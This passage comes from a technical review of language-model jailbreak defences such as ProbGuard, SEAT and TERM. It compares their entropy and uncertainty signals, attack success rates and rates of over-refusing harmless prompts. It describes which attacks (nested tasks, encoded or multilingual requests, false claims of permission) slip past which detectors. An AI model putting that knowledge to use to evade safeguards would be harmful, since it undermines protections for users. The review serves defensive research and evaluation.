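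Huang and colleagues also tried forecasting harm from hidden states, which gave a Brier score of 0.0886 on Qwen3-8B and did not work on the other models. The comparison with ProbGuard seems uneven, because ProbGuard has 8 billion parameters and the paper calls the hidden-state version a probe, which normally means a small classifier.

Hidden states did much better in *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Its detector uses hidden states just after the first token to predict whether the finished answer will be harmful. It selects the most informative numbers from each layer, averages those that behave alike, and passes the result to a small classifier. In one test, this reduced 92,160 numbers to 648 and slightly improved accuracy. ForeSight was more accurate than MULI, a detector based on early logits, with both models on all five datasets tested. With Llama-3.1-8B on HarmEval, for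 example, its accuracy was 79%, compared with 53% for MULI.

ForeSight's results suggest that the first token distribution omits useful information present inside the model, as Candogan and colleagues' comparison of probabilities with hidden states also suggested. But MULI is a much simpler detector than ProbGuard and uses fewer steps, so the results do not show that ForeSight would beat ProbGuard. ForeSight also needs retraining for each model it protects.

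ProbGuard's main practical advantage over hidden-state detectors is that it can protect a model it was not trained on, but the paper is unclear about how well the experiments show this. According to the paper, the comparison of inputs used detectors trained on Qwen3-8B, and its scores for distributions are identical to those in the main results. This suggests that the main results also came from training on Qwen3-8B alone, in which case the Llama-3 and Gemma 2 results would test ProbGuard on models it was not trained on. But elsewhere the paper lists all three models as sources of training targets.

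### Stopping jailbreaks after ten steps

To test ProbGuard as a defence, Huang and colleagues applied six attacks to 100 harmful goals from each of two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and each defence decided after ten steps whether to stop the answer. GPT-5 judged whether the answers were harmful. This test is more independent than the calibration results because it uses a different judge. The table gives the average attack success rate over the six attacks.

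| Defence | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.83% | 37.83% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.67% | 1.17% |
| XGuard | 6.83% | 0.67% |
| ProbGuard, 0.6B | 2.83% | 2.83% |
| ProbGuard, 4B | 0.83% | 1.17% |
| ProbGuard, 8B | 0.83% | 0.67% |

The 8B version let through 9 of 1,200 attempts, compared with 29 for Llama Guard 3, the best of the other methods overall. XGuard, another guard model, did equally well on HarmBench. The difference between 9 and 29 is probably not just chance, although the attempts aren't independent because the same 200 goals recur under every attack.

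The more serious problem is that a defence could score zero on this test by stopping every answer, as SmoothLLM nearly did in Yin and colleagues' comparison. Huang and colleagues set each method's threshold to give the best balance of correct and false alarms on a held-out part of PKU, so ProbGuard presumably did not stop everything there. But the main results do not include a false-positive rate for ordinary requests, so readers cannot tell whether ProbGuard separates harmful from harmless answers better than Llama Guard 3 or just stops more of both.

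This gap matters because Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard on 3,000 harmful prompts. Models refuse many such prompts, so the training included safe outcomes as well as unsafe ones. But when a model starts to comply with a harmful prompt, the answer often becomes harmful, whereas in ordinary use an answer that starts by complying is nearly always harmless. ProbGuard could use the prompt to tell these cases apart, but it would have had few ordinary requests to learn from. StreamGuard's developers did measure false positives on difficult harmless answers.

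The main results also leave out most of the disguises described earlier, with no separate tests of encoded requests, nested tasks or gradual escalation. Five of the six attacks rely mainly on optimised text, which is sometimes fluent. The sixth, PAIR, uses a language model to rewrite the request and is the closest to a disguise. It succeeded on 1 of 100 goals in each collection with the 8B version of ProbGuard, and on 6 and 7 with the 0.6B version. None of the attacks was adaptive, so the low success rates do not show how ProbGuard would perform against attackers who know about it.

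ProbGuard adds little computation. The 8B version processed 1,000 partial answers in 36.4 seconds and the 0.6B version in 12.8 seconds. These totals do not show the delay for a single user, who also has to wait for the first ten tokens. ProbGuard needs more access to the model than a text-based guard does. The experiments used 50 probabilities at each step, ten times as many as Candogan and colleagues could obtain from OpenAI's models. The *ProbGuard* model card says that results depend on the decoding strategy and the chosen threshold. It recommends testing the guard on the requests it will receive in use and, for high-risk applications, checking the answer as well.

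## SEAT and TERM, which add up warning signs over many tokens

ProbGuard makes a single forecast after ten tokens. Two other methods from 2026, SEAT and TERM, take a reading at every token and combine the readings into a running score. SEAT refuses when the score shows too much risk, while TERM uses its score to alter the model's internal computation.

### Late harm and noisy readings

Some jailbroken answers look harmless for dozens of tokens. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) compared a model's hidden states during an answer with its hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions. At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the hidden states often resembled those for harmless instructions, then drifted towards the harmful ones as the model answered. The drift took more than 37 tokens on Llama-2 but happened almost at once on Vicuna. The TrajGuard detector stopped most kinds of attack after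 an average of 18 to 33 tokens, but took about 86 to stop DeepInception, which uses nested fiction.

Checking every token also creates more chances of a false alarm. If each token in a harmless answer had an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, 87% of harmless 200-token answers would trigger at least one. *Before the Last Token* reports an extreme case in which judging each prompt by its highest score at any token flagged every jailbreak but also every harmless prompt in XSTest.

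A running average reduces the effect of isolated spikes. In TERM's notation, $\eta_t$ is the warning signal at token $t$, between 0 and 1, and the running state is

$$C_t = \rho C_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\eta_t, \qquad C_0 = 0$$

The setting $\rho$ controls how much of the past the state keeps. With $\rho = 0.9$, ten tokens in a row with a signal of 0.8 bring $C$ to $0.8 \times (1 - 0.9^{10}) \approx 0.52$. One such token followed by nine with no signal leaves $C$ at only $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.9^9 \approx 0.03$.

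The weight of an old reading in this kind of average falls quickly, halving about every 6.6 tokens at $\rho = 0.9$, every 3.1 tokens at SEAT's setting of 0.8, and every token at TERM's main setting of 0.5. The detector that Alshaalan and Rodrigues built for prompts instead keeps a running total of how far each token's entropy lies above or below normal, and resets it to zero whenever it would become negative. A long run of slightly raised values can therefore set off an alarm.

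*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found that smoothing also helps detectors that read hidden states. However, smoothing can't remove a false signal that lasts for many tokens. TrajGuard averages its readings over tokens and layers and waits for three high values in a row. A language model then reads the partial answer and decides whether to stop it. Without the language model's check, TrajGuard raised the false-positive rate by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the full system.

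### How SEAT measures risk

In *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026) designed SEAT to stop jailbreaks without refusing harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a process (a running program) in Linux. They started from the observation that, on Vicuna, such questions and harmful requests differed in the distributions of the output's entropy and of the safety scores that a second model gave to the candidate tokens.

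The paper doesn't state which group had the higher entropy, and SEAT's risk formula doesn't include entropy, so the method's success isn't evidence that uncertainty is a sign of an attack.

The second model, from *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025), is a reward model, which scores text by how desirable it is. It scores every possible next token in a single run, whereas an ordinary reward model scores one text at a time and would need 20 runs to compare 20 tokens. To train it, Qiu and colleagues used a small safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, to produce 4 million scores for partial texts from a public collection of conversations. They then fine-tuned the classifier to predict the score a text would get after each possible next token.

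SEAT writes four answers, or branches, in parallel. At each step of a branch it considers the likeliest tokens that together have about 80% of the probability. It converts each token's reward into a safety value $s_t(v)$ between 0 and 1, and calculates

$$U_t = \sum_v p_t(v)\,\big(1 - s_t(v)\big)$$

The risk is the sum of the candidate tokens' probabilities, each weighted by one minus the token's safety value. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.60 and a safety value of 0.15, and "Sorry" has a probability of 0.20 and a safety value of 0.95. The risk is then $0.60 \times 0.85 + 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.52$, nearly all of it from "Sure".

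Tan and colleagues measured how noisy this reading is on 200 harmful prompts and 200 harmless but sensitive ones. The average risk was 0.72 for the harmful prompts and 0.43 for the harmless ones, but when they compared prompts in pairs, the harmless prompt had the higher reading at 37% of decoding steps. The running average reduced this to 10%. If the pairs were random, these figures correspond to AUCs of about 0.63 and 0.90.

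The paper also proves that averaging lowers the upper limit on attack success at a given false-positive rate, assuming that the expected risk is higher for harmful requests at every step. This assumption doesn't fit cases where harm appears late. The proof also gives no guarantee at SEAT's settings. With $\rho = 0.8$, the running average is equivalent to at most $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho) = 9$ independent readings. If the average risks of harmful and benign requests differ by 0.29, the guarantee would need about 71 readings, even for a single check with a 5% false-positive rate.

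### When SEAT refuses

SEAT turns the running average of the risk, $R_t$, into a safety score for each branch:

$$S_t = 0.8\,e^{-\gamma R_t} + 0.2\,e^{-0.3\,(R_t - \mu_t)/\sigma_t}$$

The left-hand term falls as the branch's own risk grows. The right-hand term compares the branch with the others, using the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of their running averages. SEAT refuses as soon as all four branches score below 0.75. Otherwise, it returns the branch with the highest final score. One branch that stays safe enough can therefore prevent SEAT from refusing a harmless question.

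The paper's list of settings omits $\gamma$, so readers can't work out what level of risk triggers a refusal. The paper is also inconsistent about how a branch is extended. According to the text, each branch samples its tokens at random, but the written algorithm always takes the candidate with the highest safety value. Under that rule, four branches from the same prompt would be identical and comparing them would be pointless, so the software presumably samples at some stage.

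Tan and colleagues tested SEAT on Vicuna with parts of it removed to see what each part contributed. They measured over-refusal on XSTest and OR-Bench, two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Version of SEAT | Attack success rate, lowest to highest of four attacks | XSTest refused | OR-Bench refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0% to 6% | 3% | 9% |
| No token probabilities in the risk | 12% to 26% | 15% | 28% |
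| No comparison between branches | 2% to 10% | 41% | 65% |
| No comparison and no running average | 0% to 4% | 93% | 85% |
| Chooses the relatively safest branch, without averaging or refusing | 64% to 82% | – | – |

The protection comes mainly from refusing, because choosing the safest of four answers stopped few attacks by itself (last row). The two rows above it differ only in the running average, which cut refusals on XSTest from 93% to 41%. Every version used the same threshold, though, and one that tolerated more risk might have achieved some of this reduction without averaging.

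The comparison between branches may also be less valuable than it looks in this table. It always adds at least 0.2 to the safest branch's score, so removing it makes the same threshold stricter.

### SEAT's results and cost

The table compares SEAT with SafeDecoding on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama-2. The upper four rows give attack success rates and the lower two give refusals of harmless prompts.

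| Test | Vicuna, SafeDecoding | Vicuna, SEAT | Llama-2, SafeDecoding | Llama-2, SEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| PAIR | 4% | 0% | 4% | 8% |
| DeepInception | 0% | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| XSTest refused | 62% | 3% | 82% | 10% |
| OR-Bench refused | 100% | 9% | 100% | 26% |

SEAT stopped about as many attacks as SafeDecoding and refused far fewer harmless prompts. The size of that gap in refusals depends on the test, since Yang and colleagues found that SafeDecoding on Vicuna refused only 7.8% of XSTest's safe prompts. SafeDecoding's eight attack figures match those that Xu and colleagues published, which suggests that Tan and colleagues reused them. On Vicuna, RDS refused about as few harmless prompts as SEAT but let through 44% of PAIR's attacks.

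The choice of judge favours SEAT in the attack success rates, because the judge was Llama Guard 3 1B and SEAT avoids tokens that score poorly under a reward model derived from that classifier. A separate judge, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, supports the results, giving SEAT's answers average harm scores between 1.0 and 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The refusal threshold has to be set carefully. At 0.75, GCG succeeded 2% of the time and SEAT refused 3% of harmless prompts. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 raised GCG's success to 16%, and raising it to 0.80 increased refusals to 25%. The 0.75 threshold also worked well on two datasets that Tan and colleagues had not used before. Attacks succeeded 5% of the time on ReNeLLM's nested tasks, and SEAT refused 4% of prompts in OKTest, a third set of harmless but sensitive prompts. All these tests used single messages. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge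 that attackers who know the method may find ways around its fixed rules.

On a mixture of 70% ordinary, 20% sensitive and 10% harmful prompts, SEAT averaged 29.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 23.3 for the undefended model. Ordinary prompts took 38% longer, while harmful ones took slightly less time because SEAT cut their answers short. These times understate the extra computation, because the four branches run in parallel. The service also can't show any text until it has chosen a branch.

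Replacing the special reward model with the original Llama Guard 3 1B raised the time for GCG prompts on Vicuna from 22 to 51 seconds.

### What TERM measures

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, used a different kind of entropy. When a language model processes a token, each of its attention heads gives a weight to every earlier token it can use. The weights add up to one and determine how much information the head takes from each token. If a head spreads its weights $p_i$ over $K$ earlier tokens, its attention entropy is

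$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

Dividing by $\log K$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. With four earlier tokens, equal weights of 0.25 give an entropy of 1, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.12. Attention entropy measures how widely attention is spread over earlier text. It doesn't measure uncertainty about the next word, which can be low even when attention is spread widely.

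TERM averages attention entropy over all the heads in one layer and the last few tokens. A raw value means little, because a harmless prompt can cause wide attention and a short or encoded attack can cause narrow attention. TERM therefore takes a baseline $H_{\text{base}}$ from the end of each prompt and measures how far attention has widened since then:

$$\Delta_t = H_t - H_{\text{base}} - \delta$$

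The margin $\delta$ makes the method ignore small increases. Because typical deviations differ between models and between stages of an answer, TERM also divides by their recent size, using a running average $v_t$ of the squared deviations:

$$v_t = (1-\alpha)v_{t-1} + \alpha\Delta_t^2, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa\left(\Delta_t/\sqrt{v_t}\, -\, \tau\right)}}$$

The formula on the right converts the rescaled deviation into a signal between 0 and 1. At the paper's main settings ($\alpha = 0.08$, $\kappa = 20$, $\tau = 0.3$), any steady deviation that isn't tiny gives a signal close to 1 if it is positive and close to 0 if it is negative. The signal therefore mostly indicates whether attention is wider than it was at the end of the prompt.

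### How TERM changes the model's computation

Each layer of a language model adds an update to the numbers it receives. TERM multiplies one layer's update for the most recent tokens by

$$\omega_t = \max(-1,\; 1 - \beta C_t)$$

where $C_t$ is the running state described above. A multiplier of 1 leaves the layer alone, 0 cancels its update, and −1 subtracts what the layer would have added. TERM needs no example of what a refusal looks like inside the model, unlike defences that push hidden states in a fixed direction.

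With $\beta = 9$, the update falls to zero when $C_t$ reaches 0.11 and fully reverses at 0.22 or above. In the earlier example with $\rho = 0.9$, ten strong readings would reverse the update, while one strong reading followed by nine empty ones would leave a multiplier of 0.72. But with the main setting of $\rho = 0.5$, a single signal of 1 brings $C_t$ to 0.5 and reverses the update at once, so TERM barely waits for evidence to build up. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the running average doesn't ensure a weak initial response.

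Reversing the update is essential to TERM. When Dang and colleagues let TERM only shrink the update, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B still succeeded 58.3% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the undefended model and 3.0% for the full method.

They also report that removing the accumulation raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1.4% to 83.4%. This is hard to reconcile with their test of $\rho = 0.3$, which gave a refusal rate of only 2.4% on XSTest. With so little memory, the state already follows the latest signal closely, and one strong reading is enough for a full reversal. Either a small amount of memory has a surprisingly large effect, or the version without accumulation differed in some other way.

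### TERM's results

Dang and colleagues tested TERM on seven attacks and two sets of harmless prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. AIM is a persona prompt, and Jailbroken is a mixed set based on Wei and colleagues' work. The table gives attack success rates without and then with TERM. The last two rows give refusals of harmless prompts instead.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
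| AIM | 43% → 11% | 8% → 0% | 94% → 17% |
| AutoDAN | 70% → 1% | 53% → 1% | 69% → 16% |
| Encoded requests | 100% → 1% | 100% → 3% | 100% → 0% |
| GCG | 40% → 0% | 12% → 0% | 10% → 8% |
| Jailbroken | 39% → 2% | 54% → 4% | 43% → 13% |
| Multilingual requests | 78% → 3% | 86% → 1% | 99% → 10% |
| ReNeLLM (nested tasks) | 63% → 3% | 97% → 2% | 73% → 11% |
| XSTest refused | 7.2% → 1.2% | 4.0% → 1.2% | 16.8% → 5.2% |
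| OKTest refused | 4.0% → 1.7% | 6.0% → 0% | 10.7% → 8.3% |

TERM made every attack less successful, including the encoded, multilingual and nested ones that many other defences handle badly. The models also refused fewer harmless prompts with TERM than without it. These refusal figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the main settings for $\beta$ and $\rho$ gave the lowest refusal rate on XSTest among the 12 combinations that Dang and colleagues tried.

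The gains were much less consistent on newer models. The average attack success rate fell from 55% to 13% on Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 33% to 32% on Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-14B it fell from 27% to 21%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.9% to 7.4%. Nested tasks remained a weakness. ReNeLLM still succeeded 86% of the time on the 8B model and 79% on the 14B model, where TERM slightly increased its success rate.

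These averages combine improvements and regressions. On Qwen3-14B, TERM blocked 15.9% of attack prompts that had previously worked, but 8.6% that the undefended model had blocked now succeeded. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks and attacks spread over several messages to future work.

TERM adds little computation because it needs no second model or extra answer. With it, Llama-3.1-8B produced 45 tokens per second, 94.3% of its normal speed. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 2.7 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8 on Qwen2.5-7B, but hardly changed on Gemma 2.

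### A signal that does not label harm

Dang and colleagues warn that harmless answers can also produce sustained deviations, so they use $C_t$ to set the strength of the intervention, not to label a request as harmful. Their own tests for choosing which layer to monitor strongly support this warning. Attention entropy separated harmful requests from mathematics problems with an AUC near 1, but when ordinary harmless instructions replaced the mathematics problems, the AUC was close to 0.5 or lower in many layers. The most useful layers for the mathematics comparison were mainly in the early to middle part of the network, and *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) also places its entropy signal at intermediate depth.

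They also tested $C_t$ as a detector on unaltered answers, with a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless prompts. When high values were treated as suspicious, it caught almost no attacks within 32 tokens. When the detector was aligned to the direction of the signal, it caught 77%, compared with 16% for next-token entropy. This suggests that low values of $C_t$ were often the better sign of an attack, although TERM intervenes most strongly when $C_t$ is high.

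If so, a stronger signal on attacks can't be the main reason TERM stops them while still answering harmless requests. The reason may be what the layer was about to add. On Llama-3.1-8B, the intervention moved hidden states towards refusal for GCG prompts and away from it for XSTest prompts. Tokens with similar values of $C_t$ could shift in opposite directions.

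## Whether uncertainty is a sign of a disguised attack

TERM intervenes when the model's attention widens, although narrower attention was often the better sign of an attack. Other defences differ on whether high or low uncertainty is suspicious. FJD flags a prompt when the model is unsure of its first token, while LightDefense and SafeRemind intervene when uncertainty is low.

| Defence | Quantity measured | When | Suspicious reading | Action | Examples of disguises tested |
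|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FJD | Probability of the likeliest token | First token of the answer | Low | Flags the prompt | AutoDAN, encoded and handwritten prompts |
| SPD | 50 highest probabilities at each position | First five tokens | Learned from examples | Flags the prompt | AutoDAN, PAIR, persuasion |
| AED | Number of plausible next tokens | First 30 tokens | High | Gives more weight to logits computed without the prompt | AutoDAN |
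| LightDefense | Differences between answers to reworded prompts | Before the answer | Low | Makes refusal tokens likelier | PAIR, DeepInception |
| SafeRemind | Entropy of the next token | Line breaks in the thinking | Low | Adds a safety reminder | PAIR, DeepInception |
| SafeProbing | Fit of the words "illegal and unethical" | Random 20% of steps | Good fit | Stops the answer | PAIR, ReNeLLM, DRA |
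| RDS | Hidden state after each candidate token | Every token | Low classifier score | Picks the candidate with the highest score | None |
| ProbGuard | Forecast of harm from token distributions | After ten tokens | High | Stops the answer | PAIR |
| SEAT | Safety scores of likely tokens, weighted by probability | Every token | High risk | Refuses | PAIR, DeepInception, ReNeLLM |
| TERM | Spread of attention over earlier text | Every token | Wider than at the end of the prompt | Weakens or reverses one layer's update | Encoded, multilingual and nested requests |

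Only FJD and AED treat uncertainty about the next token as suspicious in itself.

### The argument from conflict to uncertainty

The argument for their approach has three premises:

- A disguise sets a model's training to be helpful against its safety training.
- This conflict spreads the token distribution, because the openings of both refusals and helpful answers become plausible.
- The distribution spreads more for attacks than for harmless requests, so a detector can tell them apart.

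A simple calculation shows how the premises can come apart. Let $\lambda$ be the probability that the answer opens with a refusal. If no token can open both a refusal and a helpful answer, the entropy of the first token is exactly

$$H = h(\lambda) + \lambda H_{\text{refuse}} + (1-\lambda) H_{\text{help}}$$

Here $H_{\text{refuse}}$ is the entropy among the refusal openings and $H_{\text{help}}$ is the entropy among the helpful ones. The conflict itself contributes $h(\lambda) = -\lambda\log_2\lambda - (1-\lambda)\log_2(1-\lambda)$, which is at most 1 bit. The table gives invented examples in which refusals have only one possible opening.

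| Request | Probability of refusal | Equally likely helpful openings | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful, firmly refused | 0.95 | 1 | 0.29 bits |
| Disguised, evenly balanced | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 bits |
| Disguised, almost fully successful | 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 bits |
| Harmless, with one natural opening | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Harmless, with many natural openings | 0 | 16 | 4.00 bits |

In this example, a conflict raises entropy only while the outcome is uncertain. A harmless request with many natural openings has four times the entropy of the most evenly balanced attack, even though it involves no conflict.

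Some tokens can begin either a refusal or a friendly reply. Llama-2, for example, begins both with "I". The first token may then be almost certain, and any conflict between the two would appear only at the next token.

Chen and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar form may also lower the model's confidence, but if so, harmless requests in that form should lower it too.

### Whether a disguise creates a conflict

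A conflict can exist only if some tendency to refuse survives the disguise. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency inside the model. They wrote 40 pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, that differed only in a key word or phrase. They then copied hidden states from the harmful version into the model while it processed the harmless one. If the model refused the harmless request, the copied state must have carried information that leads to refusal. Copying had the strongest effect in the middle layers, just after the harmful words, and a weaker effect towards the end of the prompt.

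Hu and colleagues then trained a detector, SALO, on hidden states from about 5,500 prompts, with jailbreaks filtered out. They set its threshold to flag 10% of XSTest's harmless prompts. On Mistral-7B, AutoDAN succeeded 96.8% of the time without a defence, but SALO caught 98.8% of AutoDAN's prompts. A signal related to refusal can therefore remain in a model that goes on to comply.

This supports the premise that a disguise creates a conflict, but the conflict does not have to show in the token distribution. Chen and colleagues found that AutoDAN prompts usually made Vicuna *more* confident of its first token. AutoDAN adds readable text to a request without encoding it, so the model can still process the harmful words. Hu and colleagues warn that encoded input may leave no trace of refusal if the model fails to work out what it means.

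A model that cannot decode a request will often be unable to fulfil it. False claims of permission are a harder problem, because the model can process the request correctly and still assign almost no probability to a refusal. If the claim succeeds completely, there may be no conflict to detect, and the token distribution may look the same as for an honest professional's request.

Recognising harm and refusing are also partly separate processes. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that internal signals for the two carry complementary information. A system that used these signals to control its safety reminders reduced over-refusal by an average of 29.5 percentage points across eight models, compared with a fixed reminder, but attack success rose by 4.7 points. If a model can recognise harm without a strong tendency to refuse, evidence of recognition is not enough to show a conflict.

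### Confident refusals of plain requests

Harmfulness alone does not make a model uncertain about a request. Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with Llama 3 8B in *SDialog*, a paper about a toolkit for building and studying conversational agents. They gave the model undisguised harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones, recorded the probability of every possible first token, and averaged each token's probability separately over the harmful and the harmless requests.

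For harmful requests, "I" had the highest average probability as the first token, at 0.95. First-token confidence must therefore have averaged at least 0.95, since the most likely first token for any request is at least as probable as "I". For harmless requests, the highest average was only 0.26, for "Here".

Candogan and colleagues found that, after a harmless prompt, one or two tokens usually held nearly all the probability. The average of 0.26 is lower than the model's typical confidence on harmless requests, partly because different requests call for different openings. Suppose a model were certain to open four answers with "Here", "The", "Yes" and "To" respectively. Each token would average 0.25 across the four answers, even though the model's first-token confidence was 1 every time.

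The demonstration shows that plainly harmful requests can produce very confident refusals. A detector that flags low confidence would let such requests through. That matters little if the model refuses them anyway, but it means the detector does not measure harmfulness.

### Entropy of refusals and harmful answers

*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy over whole answers instead of only the first token. It tested four models on 1,000 jailbreak attempts and averaged the entropy of the token distributions across each answer.

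| Model | Mean entropy, safe answers | Mean entropy, harmful answers | Best separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 57 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 30 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 53 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 48 points |

Harmful answers had higher entropy on all four models. The last column gives the largest gap that a single threshold can produce between the share of harmful answers above it and the share of safe answers above it (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). A gap of 30 points could mean catching 65% of harmful answers while flagging 35% of safe ones. Shen and colleagues call entropy a reliable signal, which is too strong for Llama-3.2-3B.

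Their explanation is that safety training gives a model well-practised ways of refusing, while a jailbreak creates a conflict between these refusals and unfamiliar harmful text. But the comparison does not include answers to harmless requests, so it cannot show that harmful answers have unusually high entropy. Refusals tend to be formulaic, so any detailed answer might have higher entropy than a refusal.

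Shen and colleagues' analysis of individual tokens raises the same doubt. Entropy was lowest for words that express refusal or risk and highest for words they class as signs of compliance. The compliance words include "Sure", "provide", "create" and "steps", which are also common in harmless answers.

A training experiment gives better evidence that low entropy and refusal go together. A model wrote four answers to each prompt from a safety dataset, and reinforcement learning favoured the lower-entropy ones. Nobody labelled the answers as safe or harmful. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of jailbreak attempts that failed rose from 84.3% to 99.1%. Rewarding *high* entropy instead lowered the share to 72.1%, and random rewards left it almost unchanged at 85.2%.

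As training continued, the models became more conservative and occasionally refused harmless questions. One would expect this if low entropy is a sign of refusal, whether or not the request is harmful. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using entropy to strengthen refusals than for using it to detect attacks.

### Entropy in the middle layers

The useful signal may lie in how uncertainty changes, which an average would hide. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7b. They used the logit lens, a technique that converts a hidden state from a middle layer into a token distribution, skipping the remaining layers. This gave them an entropy value for each prompt token at each of eight depths, before the model began its answer.

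They compared the average entropy with two measures of its trend. Kendall's $\tau$ considers every pair of positions in the prompt:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs where entropy rises} - \text{pairs where it falls}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If four successive tokens have entropies of 5, 4, 4.5 and 3, entropy rises in one of the six pairs and falls in the other five, so $\tau = -0.67$. The other measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps between successive tokens that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model. If that direction is downwards, the example scores 2 out of 3.

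The harmful prompts were plain requests from three standard collections. The table's first three rows give AUCs for one collection, AdvBench, against ordinary conversations, measured about 69% of the way through each model. The last row compares all three collections with JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, which resemble harmful ones.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
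| Average entropy | 0.669 | 0.889 | 0.617 |
| Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.793 | 0.826 | 0.808 |
| Monotonicity | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.741 |
| Monotonicity, similar harmless prompts | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |

Average entropy worked well on Qwen3, so it is more accurate to call it inconsistent than to say it carries little signal, as the paper's abstract does. The trend in entropy was a more consistent signal across models, but its direction varied. Entropy tended to fall through harmful prompts on Llama and Qwen3 and to rise on Gemma, so the researchers had to set the direction separately for each model.

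The trend measures failed when harmless prompts resembled harmful ones. All three AUCs in the last row are below 0.5, so the harmless prompts tended to show the pattern expected of harmful prompts more strongly than the harmful prompts did. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built, not whether its meaning is harmful. Because a disguise changes how a prompt is built, results on plain requests are weak evidence of how the measures would perform on disguised ones.

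Conflict is also an unlikely explanation because of the models used. The Llama and Gemma versions that Nikolenko and colleagues list are base models, which have not had the safety training that is supposed to cause the conflict. The trend still separated harmful from ordinary prompts on both models.

How informative a measure is also depends on the layer. The AUC for Kendall's $\tau$ on Gemma, averaged over six pairs of datasets, fell from 0.796 in the middle layer to 0.458 in the last one. But average entropy was most informative in the last layer, which produces the token distributions that most of the defences in the comparison table use. A finding about entropy in a middle layer therefore doesn't show whether entropy at the output will reveal an attack.

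### Why high and low uncertainty can both look suspicious

The defences disagree partly because they use "uncertainty" for different quantities. Suppose a model begins a refusal with "Sorry" or "Unfortunately", each with probability 0.5, and refuses every rewording of the request in similar terms. FJD might flag the request because the model's first-token confidence is low. LightDefense would give it a low uncertainty score because the answers are similar, and both measurements could be correct.

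SafeRemind uses entropy only to time its reminder, and Kim and colleagues state that low entropy is not in itself a sign of unsafe reasoning. TERM measures the entropy of the model's attention, not of its next-word prediction.

The results may also differ because the studies used different comparison groups. Shen and colleagues compared harmful answers with safe ones, while Chen and colleagues compared jailbreaks with harmless prompts. A successful jailbreak could make "Sure" almost certain as the first token and still lead to a long answer with higher average entropy than a refusal.

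Other disagreements are real, because the same measure can be higher on attacks in one setting and lower in another. First-token confidence tended to be lower on AutoDAN prompts than on harmless ones for Llama-2, but higher for Vicuna. On Vicuna 13B, the direction also depended on the attack. A defence could choose the direction separately for each model, but not for each attack, since a service does not know which kind of attack it will receive.

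The entropy formula suggests a possible but untested explanation. The same kind of jailbreak may leave it uncertain whether a model that refuses firmly, such as Llama-2, will comply, but make one compliant opening nearly certain on a model that refuses less firmly, such as Vicuna.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

A model can be very uncertain about the *next word* even when a request is harmless. If someone asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper, the model could open with "The", "On", "Every" or many other words. FJD's rule treats this uncertainty as suspicious, although the instruction FJD adds may raise the model's confidence enough to avoid a false alarm.

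Uncertainty about the *meaning of the answer* is also high, because the lighthouse keeper might rescue a sailor in one version and leave the island in another. This differs from uncertainty about wording, because answers in different words can mean the same thing. Of these defences, LightDefense comes closest to measuring uncertainty about meaning, because its score compares whole answers. It measures this only indirectly, since the answers are to altered prompts and the score depends on how the software judges similarity. LightDefense treats high uncertainty as a sign that a request is safe, so the lighthouse request would probably pass unchanged.

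Uncertainty about *whether the answer will be harmful* is close to zero, because almost every version of the story would be harmless. The forecasting methods of Huang and colleagues and Kavumba and colleagues could in principle detect that many different continuations are all safe.

A defence should act on the estimated probability of harm, not on how uncertain the outcome is. Uncertainty is greatest when the probability is 0.5 and falls towards zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1. It is 0.14 bits when the probability of harm is 0.02, and the same when the probability is 0.98 and the answer is almost certain to be harmful.

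The lighthouse request is also a hard case for the premise that attacks make the model's token distribution more spread out than harmless requests do. The answer to a harmful request presented as fiction may open with the same kind of sentence as an innocent story, so the entropy of that opening could reflect the request for a story rather than its purpose.

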